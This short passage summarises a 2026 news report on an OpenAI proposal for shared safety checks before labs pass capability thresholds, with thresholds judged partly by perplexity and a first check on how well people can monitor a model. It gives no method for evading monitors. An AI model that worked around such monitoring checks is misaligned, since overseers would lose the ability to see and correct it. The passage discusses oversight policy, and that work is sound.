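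OpenAI has proposed a shared version of step-by-step scaling. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would use perplexity and other tests to decide when a model had reached a threshold. Perplexity is calculated from the loss, so it misses most of the effect of reasoning training. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified where the first threshold would be or how a developer could pass the check.
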